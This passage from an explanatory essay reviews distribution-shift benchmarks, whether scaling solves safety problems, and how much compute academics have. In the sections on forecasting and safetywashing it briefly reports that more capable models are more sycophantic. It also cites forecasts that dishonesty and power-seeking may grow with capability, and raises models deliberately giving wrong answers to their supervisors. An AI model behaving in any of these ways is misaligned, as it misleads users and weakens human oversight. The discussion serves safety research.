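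According to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Carlini's reasons included frustration with how hard it was to publish research after Google merged its Brain group into DeepMind. Carlini also thought that making AI safe and secure would take a lot of progress soon, and that no single organisation could do it. These reasons had little to do with whether scale had solved anything.

For most of the others, the public record gives dates and job titles but no reasons. CLIP's results may have influenced them, but in the same years language models became far more capable, AI companies were hiring, and some of these researchers finished their doctorates, which is when people often change subjects anyway. Showing that the scaling results caused the moves would require comparing these researchers with similar ones in parts of machine learning that scaling had changed less. Even that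 would not show whether a person who left thought the problem was solved, hopeless or just less interesting than the alternatives.

These researchers are also mostly well known and had more choice than others about where to work, so their careers may not be typical of the many people who published one or two papers on domain generalisation.

### Who kept working on distribution shift?

Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel's group in Tübingen, which includes Mayilvahanan, is the clearest case of continuity. In 2018 Bethge co-wrote a comparison of generalisation in people and neural networks. In 2019 he and Brendel co-wrote a paper, led by Robert Geirhos, which found that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The group's 2024 experiment also used texture to define its domains.

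Others kept the subject as part of broader work. Aditi Raghunathan, a co-author of *Accuracy on the Line*, later worked with Kumar on how fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. Koh, the first author of WILDS, still lists the theory and practice of reliable machine learning as his interests in Schmidt Sciences' *Pang Wei Koh*. In 2024 he and Schmidt studied the benefits of multilingual training data with Thao Nguyen, who had led the experiments on mixing sources of image-text pairs. Schmidt also co-wrote *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that year. In Stanford HAI's *Tatsunori Hashimoto*, Hashimoto describes robustness and worst-case performance as a "lens" for studying problems in machine learning, including those of large language models.

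Mayilvahanan and colleagues seem to overstate the decline when they write that the study of domain generalisation "mostly came to a halt" once models could train on web data with examples from seemingly every domain. They give no publication count to support this, and Salaudeen, Kempf, Son and their colleagues all published on the subject in 2025. Physicists were still adapting Deep CORAL to radiation detectors in 2026.

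A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Researchers may have kept publishing about small datasets while few of them checked whether the largest models could handle a domain they had never seen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested generalisation to new domains after training on tens of millions of images, none of them from the test domains. They want the field to make domain generalisation a central benchmark again, and they released their filtered datasets and trained models to help.

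Yearly publication counts are limited evidence of whether interest in the subject declined. Some research on the same failures now appears under other names, such as robust fine-tuning, spurious correlations or compositional generalisation, so a falling count for "domain generalisation" could partly reflect a change of vocabulary. The count could also have risen while the subject's share of machine learning research shrank, because the field as a whole has grown.

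## Are the robustness benchmarks still useful?

Researchers still report accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet, but now mostly to compare pretrained models rather than robustness methods. The table combines scores from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025). Each paper describes an image model from Meta and also tests SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model from Google. The first three rows are zero-shot scores. For the others, researchers trained a new output layer on ImageNet and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table includes CoCa, a Google model from 2022, to show how much scores have changed since then.

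| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa, zero-shot | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 |
| SigLIP 2, new output layer | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 |
| Perception Encoder, new output layer | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 |
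| DINOv3, new output layer | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 |

### Which test sets are saturated?

ImageNet-R is saturated for the largest models. The best score has risen by only 0.1 percentage points since 2022, or 30 of its 30,000 images. ImageNet-A is approaching saturation, with a best score of 92.6%, compared with the 77.1% that Radford and colleagues reported for their largest CLIP model in 2021.

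Scores on ObjectNet are still improving. Perception Encoder reached 88.2%, 5.5 points higher than CoCa, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 79.0% when it had to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes, so a harder version of the test already exists.

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch are harder to interpret. Zero-shot scores have stayed at about 80% and 77%, and CoCa is still slightly ahead on both. The models may have stopped improving, or the remaining errors may be mostly in the labels.

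Comparing zero-shot use with a new output layer is still informative. From Perception Encoder's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 75.8% on ImageNet-V2. The model scores 4.4 points above that prediction, and this margin is its effective robustness. With the new output layer, the margin is 0.3 points, and accuracy on the other four shifted sets is 3.6 to 8.0 points lower than in zero-shot use. CLIP had shown the same loss, and much better pretraining has not removed it. Different teams produced the two sets of scores, and some of the difference on ObjectNet may come from how they handled its classes.

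The robustness test sets also separate small models from large ones more clearly than ImageNet does. The smallest Perception Encoder is 7 points less accurate than the largest on ImageNet, but 30 points less accurate on ImageNet-A.

Some developers have stopped reporting results on the robustness benchmarks. *TIPSv2* (2026) evaluates an image model on nine tasks, including depth estimation and image search, but its only ordinary classification test is ImageNet. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) also uses ImageNet as its only ordinary classification test.

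Models have more room to improve on WILDS. Its 2.0 version added unlabelled data to eight datasets. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and measures stayed the same, so old and new results are comparable. Many methods that used the extra data still failed to beat ordinary training. The only clear successes were on the tumour slides and the satellite images.

On the wildlife camera benchmark, Koh and colleagues originally reported a macro F1 score of 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight. FLYP, a 2022 method that fine-tunes CLIP with its pretraining loss, has the highest score for new cameras, 46, on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page that collects published results.

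A large vision transformer with ordinary training scored 41.4, so a better network probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points gained since the first baseline. Wizwand's page is unofficial and may lack recent work, but its newest visible result is from August 2023, which suggests that people stopped competing on this dataset well before solving it.

### What can a test measure once its domain is familiar?

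When a test's domain is common in the training data, as drawings are in web data, a high score could come from either generalisation or familiarity. A low score still shows a weakness, because a model that has seen millions of drawings should be able to recognise a drawn dog.

Even ImageNet, the standard test of performance on familiar data, is now closer to some models' training data than to others'. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), DINOv2's developers collected web images similar to the training images of ImageNet and eight other benchmarks, then removed near duplicates of the test images. The removal prevents the model from memorising test images, but the selection still makes images like those in the benchmarks more common in training. DINOv3's training data included ImageNet itself.

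Researchers can build new tests, but they still have to establish which data is unfamiliar to each model. *AdaLoop* (2026) introduces 24 visual tasks, such as jigsaws and paper folding, each with an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution version. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% in-distribution and 80.6% out-of-distribution, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. These models took the tests zero-shot, so neither version is in-distribution for them in the usual sense. The lower scores show that the out-of-distribution versions are harder for these models, but don't establish that unfamiliarity is the reason.

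### Choosing training data

Shifted test sets remain useful for comparing training datasets, because the comparison doesn't require the test domain to be new to the model. Samir Gadre, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues built DataComp (2023) for this purpose. Entrants all use the same training code and amount of compute, and compete only on which data they select. In the main track, they choose from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web.

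DataComp tests the resulting CLIP models zero-shot on 38 datasets. Six are shifted versions of ImageNet (the five in the table above and ImageNet-O), and three come from WILDS (the tumour slides, satellite images and wildlife cameras). Each dataset counts equally in the overall average, so the six ImageNet variants make up about 16% of it. DataComp also reports a separate average for these six. A model trained on the organisers' best selection of 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size.

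Nguyen and colleagues found that no single data source was best on every shift, so the dataset with the highest average score may be a poor choice for someone whose images are mostly sketches.

Developers also use the shifted sets to decide whether new training data is worth adding. *Perception Encoder* describes fine-tuning an image model on up to 17 million videos with generated captions. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points and levelled off at about 7 million videos. Someone who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that the later videos were useless. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses the shifted sets to help choose the size of CLIP's text network.

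### Rebuilding a test to detect overfitting

Recht and colleagues rebuilt a test set to check for overfitting. This method also works for language models, which can overfit more directly because their training text may contain the test questions.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built GSM1k, a private set of more than 1,000 new maths problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used public test. Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the most capable models showed little sign of overfitting. Accuracy tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests partial memorisation.

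A drop in scores could also mean that the new problems are harder. The strongest models' steady scores are only weak evidence against this, because models that solve nearly everything would also lose little on slightly harder problems. In Recht and colleagues' study, by contrast, every model lost accuracy and the ranking hardly changed. Comparing many models therefore helps researchers distinguish memorisation from a change in difficulty, which they couldn't do from one model's drop alone.

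### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that installs a model usually has plenty of its own images but few labels for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy in this situation. For two models $f$ and $f'$, agreement is how often they give the same answer, whether or not it is right:

$$\mathrm{agr}(f,f') = P\big(f(x) = f'(x)\big)$$

Where neural networks show accuracy on the line, their agreement on ID and OOD data also follows a line, with about the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

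$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

Fitting the second line requires no labels, so the hospital can estimate $a$ and $b$ from it and use them in the first. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of familiar images and 70% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 80%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of −0.08. A model that gets 95% of familiar images right should then get about 86.5% of new ones right. In practice, researchers would use many pairs.

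The method also shows when its estimate is unreliable. If the agreement points don't form a line, the accuracy points probably don't either. The method partly meets the demand in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a model should detect when it is performing badly, but the estimate applies to a whole set of images and can't identify which patient's diagnosis is wrong.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned large models. Copies of one pretrained model start out almost identical, so after fine-tuning they may share too many mistakes for their agreement to be useful. Giving each copy a different random output layer before fine-tuning reliably produced the line, while changing only the order or selection of the training examples did not.

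Models can still agree because they share a bias. Two networks that both rely on landscape would both label a cow on a beach as a camel. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a linear trend under every shift, and describes an experiment in which dividing images by how blue they were made agreement a misleading guide to accuracy. It's also hard to know which estimation method to trust. In *ODP Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies had used inconsistent procedures and mostly covered few real datasets, so they built a common benchmark for these methods. Researchers can now use the old shifts to test each method by hiding the labels and checking how well it predicts accuracy.

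### The case against the benchmarks

Label errors make small differences between good models hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, allowing several labels per image. For 13.8% of the images, either the original label was not among the new ones or no ImageNet class fitted.

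GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with the new labels, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On 5.8% of the images, EVA-02's answer matched the old labels but not the new ones, so it had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits. One SigLIP 2 model also moved from sixth to fourth in the ranking, and the largest DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh.

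The new labels aren't perfect either. When annotators reviewed images for which GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, they adopted its label or added it to their own in about half of the single-label cases. Kisel and colleagues did not relabel the shifted sets, but ImageNet-V2 probably has similar faults, because its creators followed ImageNet's original procedure.

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that validation and test scores correlate only weakly on the wildlife camera images in WILDS, which makes it hard to choose a model. Small changes to the training settings also improved the baseline scores by a relatively large amount, mainly on the satellite images. A new method could therefore appear to improve robustness when it was just tuned more carefully than the baseline.

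Another objection is that the ImageNet variants test a narrow task, choosing one name for a picture from a fixed list. The large version of DINOv3 does about as well as a Perception Encoder of similar size on ImageNet-R (88.1% against 87.7%) and ObjectNet (74.8% against 74.9%). But *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) connected image models to language models and tested them on questions about charts, documents and photographs. The same DINOv3 network, paired with a small language model, came 147th and scored only 8.1 on documents, so its robustness scores would not have helped someone choose a model for reading invoices.

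Many published gains are also too small to matter in practice. Fine-tuning on videos raised the final Perception Encoder's ImageNet-A score from 91.2% to 92.6%, which means it classified about 105 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly. An online shop would be unlikely to notice this improvement, though a hospital would notice if a tumour classifier's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

### What made a benchmark last?

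The ImageNet variants outlasted the methods mainly because the variants specify only test images and classes. OpenAI could run CLIP on them without further training, though nobody had designed them for such a model. DomainBed also specifies the training domains and the starting network. This made its comparison of methods fair, but it provides no obvious way to evaluate a zero-shot model trained on the web.

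How long a test stayed informative also depended on what made it hard. ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and it became much easier as networks improved. ImageNet-R was hard because its styles were rare in training data. The wildlife camera test in WILDS still reflects a real problem, since every new camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals. WILDS also reports scores on familiar data, so users can see how much accuracy a model loses under the shift.

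Recht and colleagues' most lasting contribution may be their procedure for rebuilding a test, because public images and questions eventually end up in training data. When that happens, someone can repeat the procedure to make a new test. GSM1k is an example from mathematics. Keeping the new test private keeps it out of training data for longer, but then outsiders can't check its labels.

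## How can one tell in advance whether scale will solve a safety problem?

In July 2020, Taori and colleagues expected that closing the accuracy gap under distribution shift would probably take new algorithmic ideas, because even a thousand times more training data had left most of the gap open. Their forecast can now be checked against OpenAI's paper on CLIP, which came out eight months later. People who choose safety problems today have to make the same kind of forecast, usually with less data.

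The forecast was reasonable given the numbers. On ImageNet-V2, the best model trained on extra data lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the baseline, after training on about 230 times as many images as ImageNet contains. At that rate of improvement per tenfold increase in data, removing the remaining 7.5 points would have taken about 16 more tenfold increases. CLIP's training set was only a third larger than that model's, yet CLIP lost about half as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as ordinary models did. The extrapolation failed because it was based only on the amount of data, while CLIP's improvement came from a different kind of data.

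Taori and colleagues found that the gains from extra data were very uneven, which is hard to explain if the amount of data is what matters. They also noted that more data might start to help only once accuracy on familiar images was nearly saturated. Their experiments with subsets of ImageNet couldn't have shown this.

Researchers had also seen apparently hard tests become easy very quickly. Among models more accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter images for ImageNet-A, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. When SWAG, a common-sense test built by similar filtering, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues concluded that such filtering produces tests that are hard only for existing kinds of model. That is probably right, but BERT was also an early case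 of broad pretraining closing a large gap.

Part of the forecast still stands. Even the best zero-shot models lose about 5 points on ImageNet-V2, although its photographs may simply be harder. Taori and colleagues also asked for a better understanding of how training data affects robustness, which turned out to be the right question. They warned that other shifts would remain even if someone solved the ones they had tested, and that warning has held up well. It is debatable whether CLIP counts as a new algorithmic idea, since its training method seems to have mattered mainly because it made web images usable.

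### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had already made a general case for relying on scale. It argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Over slightly longer than a typical project, however, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of using it.

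Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

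The robustness methods fit this pattern fairly well. DANN and IRM encode a researcher's idea of what should stay the same between domains, and CLIP did better on many shifts without any such idea. But the lesson is hard to use as a forecast. It gives no dates, and Sutton's examples are tasks where success is easy to recognize, such as winning at chess. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that much ordinary work first requires defining a good result in a way that resists reward hacking. Many safety problems lack such a definition. The article also objects that adding computation is often impractical, and offers Stockfish, the top chess program, as a counterexample from one of the fields Sutton draws on.

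The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within the month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that one has to count everything a solution requires, and that every solution so far has required a great deal of human ingenuity somewhere. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) summarises his objection and a similar one from Whiteson. It gives the example of convolution, a part of image networks that people designed so that a network can recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

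Sutton could accept much of this, since he objects to building in what people have discovered, not to designing methods that discover things. CLIP supports both sides. Nobody at OpenAI gave it a rule about sketches, but its researchers still used ingenuity, applying it to the dataset and the training objective instead of a robustness penalty.

### Avoiding work that raises capabilities

Before his 2023 talk, Dan Hendrycks co-wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts that advised researchers to prefer safety work that does little to improve models' general capabilities. He and his co-author worried that work which also raises capabilities could bring dangerous systems sooner. For each research area, they asked how far general progress would help with the problem and, separately, how far work on the problem would add to general progress.

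Their answers to the first question are also forecasts. They thought that general progress barely helped adversarial robustness. They thought it helped somewhat with anomaly detection, but that the problem would still be far from solved if a model's accuracy were extrapolated to 100%. They saw little evidence that honesty improves by default, and expected that dishonesty might work better for more capable models. They also thought that models would probably become less averse to gaining power.

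Distribution shift shows why one should ask separately whether safety research advances general capabilities and whether scale will solve the problem. IRM, DANN and group DRO rarely raised accuracy, so work on them did little for general capabilities and would easily have passed a rule against advancing capabilities. Broad pretraining still overtook these methods on many shifts. In 2019, a researcher who checked only for side effects on capabilities would have had no warning of this.

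### Measuring what rises with capability

Hendrycks later contributed the idea for a study that measures the effect of general progress instead of judging it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ ordinary tests of capability, such as maths problems and medical exam questions.
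2. Rescale each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test.
3. Find the first principal component $v$, the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most, and compute each model's capability score as its entry in $Bv$.
4. Score the same models on a safety test, with higher numbers meaning safer, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

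The study used 12 capability tests to compare 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have had no chat training. A single capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in test results among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Among the base models, the score's rank correlation with training compute was 0.965, so ranking these models by capability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by compute.

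Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties among $n$ models, it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and $r = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, so safety follows capability almost exactly. If the safety ranks are instead 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and $r$ is 0.3, which five models could easily produce by chance.

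Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low, while their capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The table gives some of their results. Two rows are for image classifiers, and the rest are for chat models.

| Safety property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs that fooled an older network | ImageNet-A | 0.98 |
| Answering questions on long texts, for research on supervising models | QuALITY | 0.89 |
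| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Handling sentences written to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Reporting accurate confidence | Calibration error on MMLU | 0.20 |
| Refusing harmful requests under automated attack | GCG | −0.28 |
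| Classifying images altered to fool the network | PGD on ImageNet | −0.42 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

(For the image tests and for calibration, capability means accuracy on ImageNet or MMLU.)

About half of the safety tests in the study correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable models will probably improve on these properties anyway, provided the tests measure them well, and that safety researchers should work on other problems. More capable models were better at recognising what is right but also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. This contrast fits the evidence on goals.

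Adversarial robustness appears at both ends of the table because the tests differ. ANLI and ImageNet-A are fixed collections of inputs that fooled models of their day, so better models do well on them. The attacks on refusals and on individual images gave low or negative correlations, but these results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings can easily produce a correlation as far from zero as 0.39, so −0.28 may mean no relationship. Ren and colleagues call these attacks dynamic, but they attacked chat models with ready-made sets of prompts rather than searching for each model's weak points. They tested the image attacks only on adversarially trained networks, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary pretraining.

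Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. A well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, adds the calibration error to a second term that is small when the model is accurate. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $p$ for how often the model is right at that confidence, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

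A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, but gets a better (lower) score of $0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925$. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error alone. A developer who reported only the Brier score could therefore present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

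Ren and colleagues also conclude that intuitive arguments predict these correlations poorly, but the judgements in *Pragmatic AI Safety* did rather well. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and his co-author had noted there that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and that hand-written adversarial texts seemed to improve general capabilities while automated attacks hardly did. However, these judgements relied partly on earlier measurements, and Hendrycks worked on both projects, so this isn't an independent test of intuition.

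### Objections to the method

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that more capable models are often newer and may have received more safety training, so the correlation could reflect that training instead of capability. Among base models, the correlation was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA, 0.64 for MT-Bench and −0.66 for sycophancy, which makes safety training unlikely as the main explanation for these tests. The objection is much harder to dismiss for refusals, which depend on safety training. adamk replied that the correlations don't establish causes, and that the method makes most sense for models trained in the same way.

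Another reader asked about the size of the improvement. If five models, in order of capability, score 40.0%, 40.1%, 40.2%, 40.3% and 40.4% on a safety test, capability and score have a perfect rank correlation even though the property being tested hardly changes. adamk agreed that the spread of scores also matters. When the spread is small, a targeted method may improve the property far more than a better model would.

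Even a large and steady improvement may not be enough to meet people's needs. For example, according to the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, an ordinary model would need 97.6% accuracy on ImageNet to reach 95% on ImageNet-V2, and errors in ImageNet's labels may make that ImageNet score unattainable.

The improvement may also come too late. In Ren and colleagues' study, the models that avoided more misconceptions also knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Waiting for scale to improve truthfulness means accepting its other effects, such as this knowledge, in the meantime. Ren and colleagues say that greater capability doesn't necessarily lower overall risk.

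Some of the tests are also poor proxies for the problems they represent. Researchers use QuALITY in experiments on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. A high score shows that a model can answer the questions, but it is very little evidence of whether anyone could catch the model giving wrong answers on purpose. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current tests don't isolate this kind of safety property. Their correlation is therefore a good reason to stop using such a score as evidence of safety, but not to abandon work on supervision.

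A more awkward objection is that research may itself make a property improve with scale. adamk and colleagues say that researchers should ideally find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Adversarial training does some of this for language models, since larger models learn more from each example. A high correlation between safety and capability can therefore result from successful safety research, and would have been low before that research. Ren and colleagues partly account for this by advising researchers to judge a technique by whether it makes safety rise with scale, and to move on once a widely used technique does.

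The correlations can also change as models improve, and the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. adamk and colleagues note that truthfulness had followed scale less closely among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to predict that sycophancy would also come to follow scale more closely. Canale's later estimates, which used a different measure, showed no clear improvement in sycophancy with scale.

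### Would the method have worked in 2020?

The 78 ordinary models in Taori and colleagues' study allow a rough check. Their ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet. By the standard in *Safetywashing*, researchers should have left both benchmarks to general progress but worked on effective robustness, because it has almost no relationship with ImageNet accuracy among ordinary models.

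Ren and colleagues recommend measures that remove the influence of capability. Someone who followed that recommendation in 2020 would have concluded that scale would not improve effective robustness, and CLIP's results would have proved them wrong within a year. The correlation was accurate for models trained on ImageNet, but it gave no information about what would happen when developers trained on web data instead.

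The 30 models trained on extra data would have been a better guide. Few of them were robust to new photographs, but some of their gains on ImageNet-R were larger than any robustness method had achieved. This was evidence that training on extra data, which developers were likely to do anyway, could greatly improve scores. To forecast whether scale will solve a safety problem, one can likewise look for models that already depart from the trend and ask whether developers will soon adopt, for other reasons, what makes those models different.

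An explanation of why a failure occurs can also support a forecast where a trend can't. For instance, Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue, based on how fine-tuning sets the weights, that pretraining doesn't override bias in the fine-tuning data. They could test this on altered ImageNet pictures without waiting for larger models.

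## What should safety researchers with little compute work on?

Experiments like those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues take far less compute than training a new CLIP model. Most academic researchers have to work at about the scale of these experiments, so their compute affects which safety problems they can usefully study.

### How much compute do academics have?

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so these percentages are rough.

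Larger studies of published papers found similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large pretrained models and found a median of four GPUs. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and when researchers were asked about 140 papers, 46% of the projects had used more than the paper reported. For language research, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.7% of the 2025 papers with a stated GPU count used nine or more. The chips had also become much faster, and the median paper's hardware could do about 14 times as many operations per second in 2025 as in 2020.

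The largest models grew faster still. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) estimates that academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive notable models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

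Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long pretraining several older models would take on academic hardware. The table gives the times in days with the fastest settings they found.

| Model | Parameters | Four RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (language) | 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 325 million | 45 | 14 | 4 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
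| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

OpenAI's largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 V100 GPUs, according to Radford and colleagues. The same run would take more than two years on four V100s, or about ten months on four A100s, which are about two and a half times as fast on paper. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, or $45 per GPU per day. At that rate, one CLIP run would cost about $55,000. A university could afford that once, but a controlled study needs many runs. Repeating Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of six data sources at this scale would cost about $330,000, plus the cost of any failed runs.

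Public programmes provide some of the compute these researchers lack. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run a permanent version. Another NSF programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly, but its current award ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on these national resources.

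Most researchers don't need a cluster that could train CLIP. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, expected few researchers to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many to need four to eight. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, lists several programmes through which developers offer access to their models, including Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Researchers can test a finished model this way, but they can't find out how different training data would have changed the results.

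### Why funders supported robustness research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made robustness one of its four research areas, although CLIP was already public. The paper focused on problems where greater capability could make models less safe, or that would otherwise become harder during the decade. Its main example of a natural shift was rare events, such as a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Neither web data nor petabytes of driving data had made cars reliable in such cases.

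Hendrycks and colleagues also argued for starting early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Researchers also need time to find faults in safety methods. A flaw in a peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, went unnoticed for years.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of that paper's co-authors, addressed pretraining more directly in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals. He granted that larger models generally do better out of distribution and that pretraining often closes much of the robustness gap. But these gains depend on pretraining data that resemble the new situation, and early evidence suggested that larger models did worse on some shifts. Most tests also scored single classifications, while he expected the largest risks to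 come from systems that carry out complex, coherent behaviour. He therefore asked for realistic shifts that pretraining data don't cover, or on which larger models do worse.

Steinhardt ranks what researchers can know about a failure by how much it helps with forecasting:

1. Someone has found an example of it.
2. Someone has studied it systematically.
3. Researchers know whether it grows or shrinks with more data or larger models.
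4. Researchers can say by how much.

He gives Taori and colleagues' study as an example of the fourth level. This is a good reason to fund such work even if no robustness method ever succeeds. Open Philanthropy funded a similar study, *Accuracy on the Line*, though Miller and colleagues acknowledge the award without giving the funder's reasons.

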